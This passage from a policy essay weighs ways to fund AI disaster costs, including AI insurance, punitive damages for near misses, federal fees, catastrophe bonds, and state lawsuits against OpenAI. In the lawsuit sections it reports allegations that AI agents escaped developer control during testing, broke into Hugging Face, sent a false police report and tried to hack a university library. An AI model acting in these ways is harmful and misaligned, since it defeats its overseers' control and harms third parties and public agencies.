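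Insurers also sell policies written for AI. Leung and colleagues list one from Armilla for up to $25 million and one from AIUC for $50 million, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The researchers found a public position on 461 combinations of threat and product. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7 percent of these and excluded it in 19.7 percent. Those shares are a poor guide to the market as a whole, because more than half of the 26 products in the study were AI policies. The study also relied on public statements, and the contracts may cover less than those statements suggest.

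They found no product that covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and thousands of businesses claim at once. Insurance depends on most customers not claiming in the same year. If a state required every frontier developer to carry $1 billion of coverage, that would be 20 times AIUC's $50 million. The requirement could effectively ban smaller developers, or leave the rest to insure themselves.

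### Proposals to cover AI disasters

*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil about his proposal to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" events. When an AI system did limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If one in 10,000 such incidents would cause $1 trillion in harm, the developer would owe $100 million in punitive damages for each incident, on top of ordinary compensation. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that they could pay damages and insurers would have a reason to check on them.

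Judges and juries would put a dollar figure on the risk, and insurers would build the courts' decisions into premiums. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and vary widely, and that this use of punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. The first objection is more serious. If a jury thought one incident in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the damages in the example would be $1 billion, and nobody could show which figure was right. The method also works only if a near miss comes before the disaster.

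Trout would have the federal government provide the coverage and charge for it in advance. Developers whose training runs exceed a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each run. The fee would rise with the computing power used, adjusted for gains in efficiency. The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each kind in a yearly survey.

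To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts say the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 percent, but the group predicted that only 20 percent would, those 30 percent earn a bonus. A developer would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests excluding each developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

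This would improve on the fees that the government once charged nuclear plants for its own coverage. Trout notes that those fees multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an owner couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely. The main objection to the survey is that it rewards answers that are surprisingly popular, whether or not they are accurate. If all the experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low and nobody will lose a bonus. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

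Trout also wants the government to spend the fees on AI programs such as safety research, with a matching formula that favors projects several developers support. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Good research could prevent a disaster, but if one happened anyway, the money spent on research would be gone and taxpayers would have to pay the claims.

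AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which work very differently from performance bonds despite the name. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage, and the developer doesn't have to repay the investors.

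Investors would price the bonds with help from an independent index of each developer's safety practices. The article's estimate of 10 to 14 percent interest combines an assumed expected loss of 2 percent a year with four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support about $350 million to $500 million in bonds. That is no more than the private insurance at a single nuclear site, although the article's forecast is that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

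The main objection is that AI has no loss records comparable to those investors use to price hurricane and earthquake risk. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this the core challenge of insuring AI. The proposal responds that if the bonds failed to sell, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors may also refuse to buy because they can't estimate the risk. An AI disaster would probably push down technology stocks too, so investors who held both the bonds and those stocks would lose money on both at once.

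Victims may also wait years for payment if it depends on a court finding. Payment based on a technical trigger is quick, but the trigger might miss the disaster that happens. The article suggests moving the money into escrow when a technical trigger occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability. A government that wanted its own response costs covered would have to write them into the terms, as the Price-Anderson Act does.

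### Recovering costs in court

Without a bond or insurance, a government may have to sue after the damage is done. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

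Public costs are part of the argument for the suit, but the complaint's title doesn't list damages or reimbursement among the state's demands. Bonta is asking for an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost, and to pay $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). None of these demands covers the hours that public employees spent on the incidents.

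If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities the state named, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled about safety. California reserves such penalties for enforcing consumer protection law, so the money wouldn't pay for a public hospital to secure its network. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

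The request for abatement, which means ending a nuisance, is the most likely to fund public work. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes, and they later settled for $305 million. Bonta could argue for a similar fund to protect public computer systems. But the lead paint was still on the walls and had to be removed, while a court might decide that OpenAI can end this nuisance without a fund, by changing how it tests models. Abatement also pays only for removing a hazard, so it would not reimburse agencies for what they have already spent.

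Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November want only a court order. Yet Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents that must have taken up public employees' time, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

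Lawsuits have the same weakness as fees, because a company may run out of money before a court orders it to pay. Agencies that sue must also overcome the rule against billing for ordinary emergency services. A state could remove that obstacle by copying the Price-Anderson definition and making developers liable for the reasonable additional costs of responding to a serious AI incident. It could then require a bond for those costs alone. Sureties would be more likely to offer such a bond, because an agency can estimate the cost of investigating a false police report or rebuilding a hacked server far more reliably than anyone can estimate the cost of a catastrophe.
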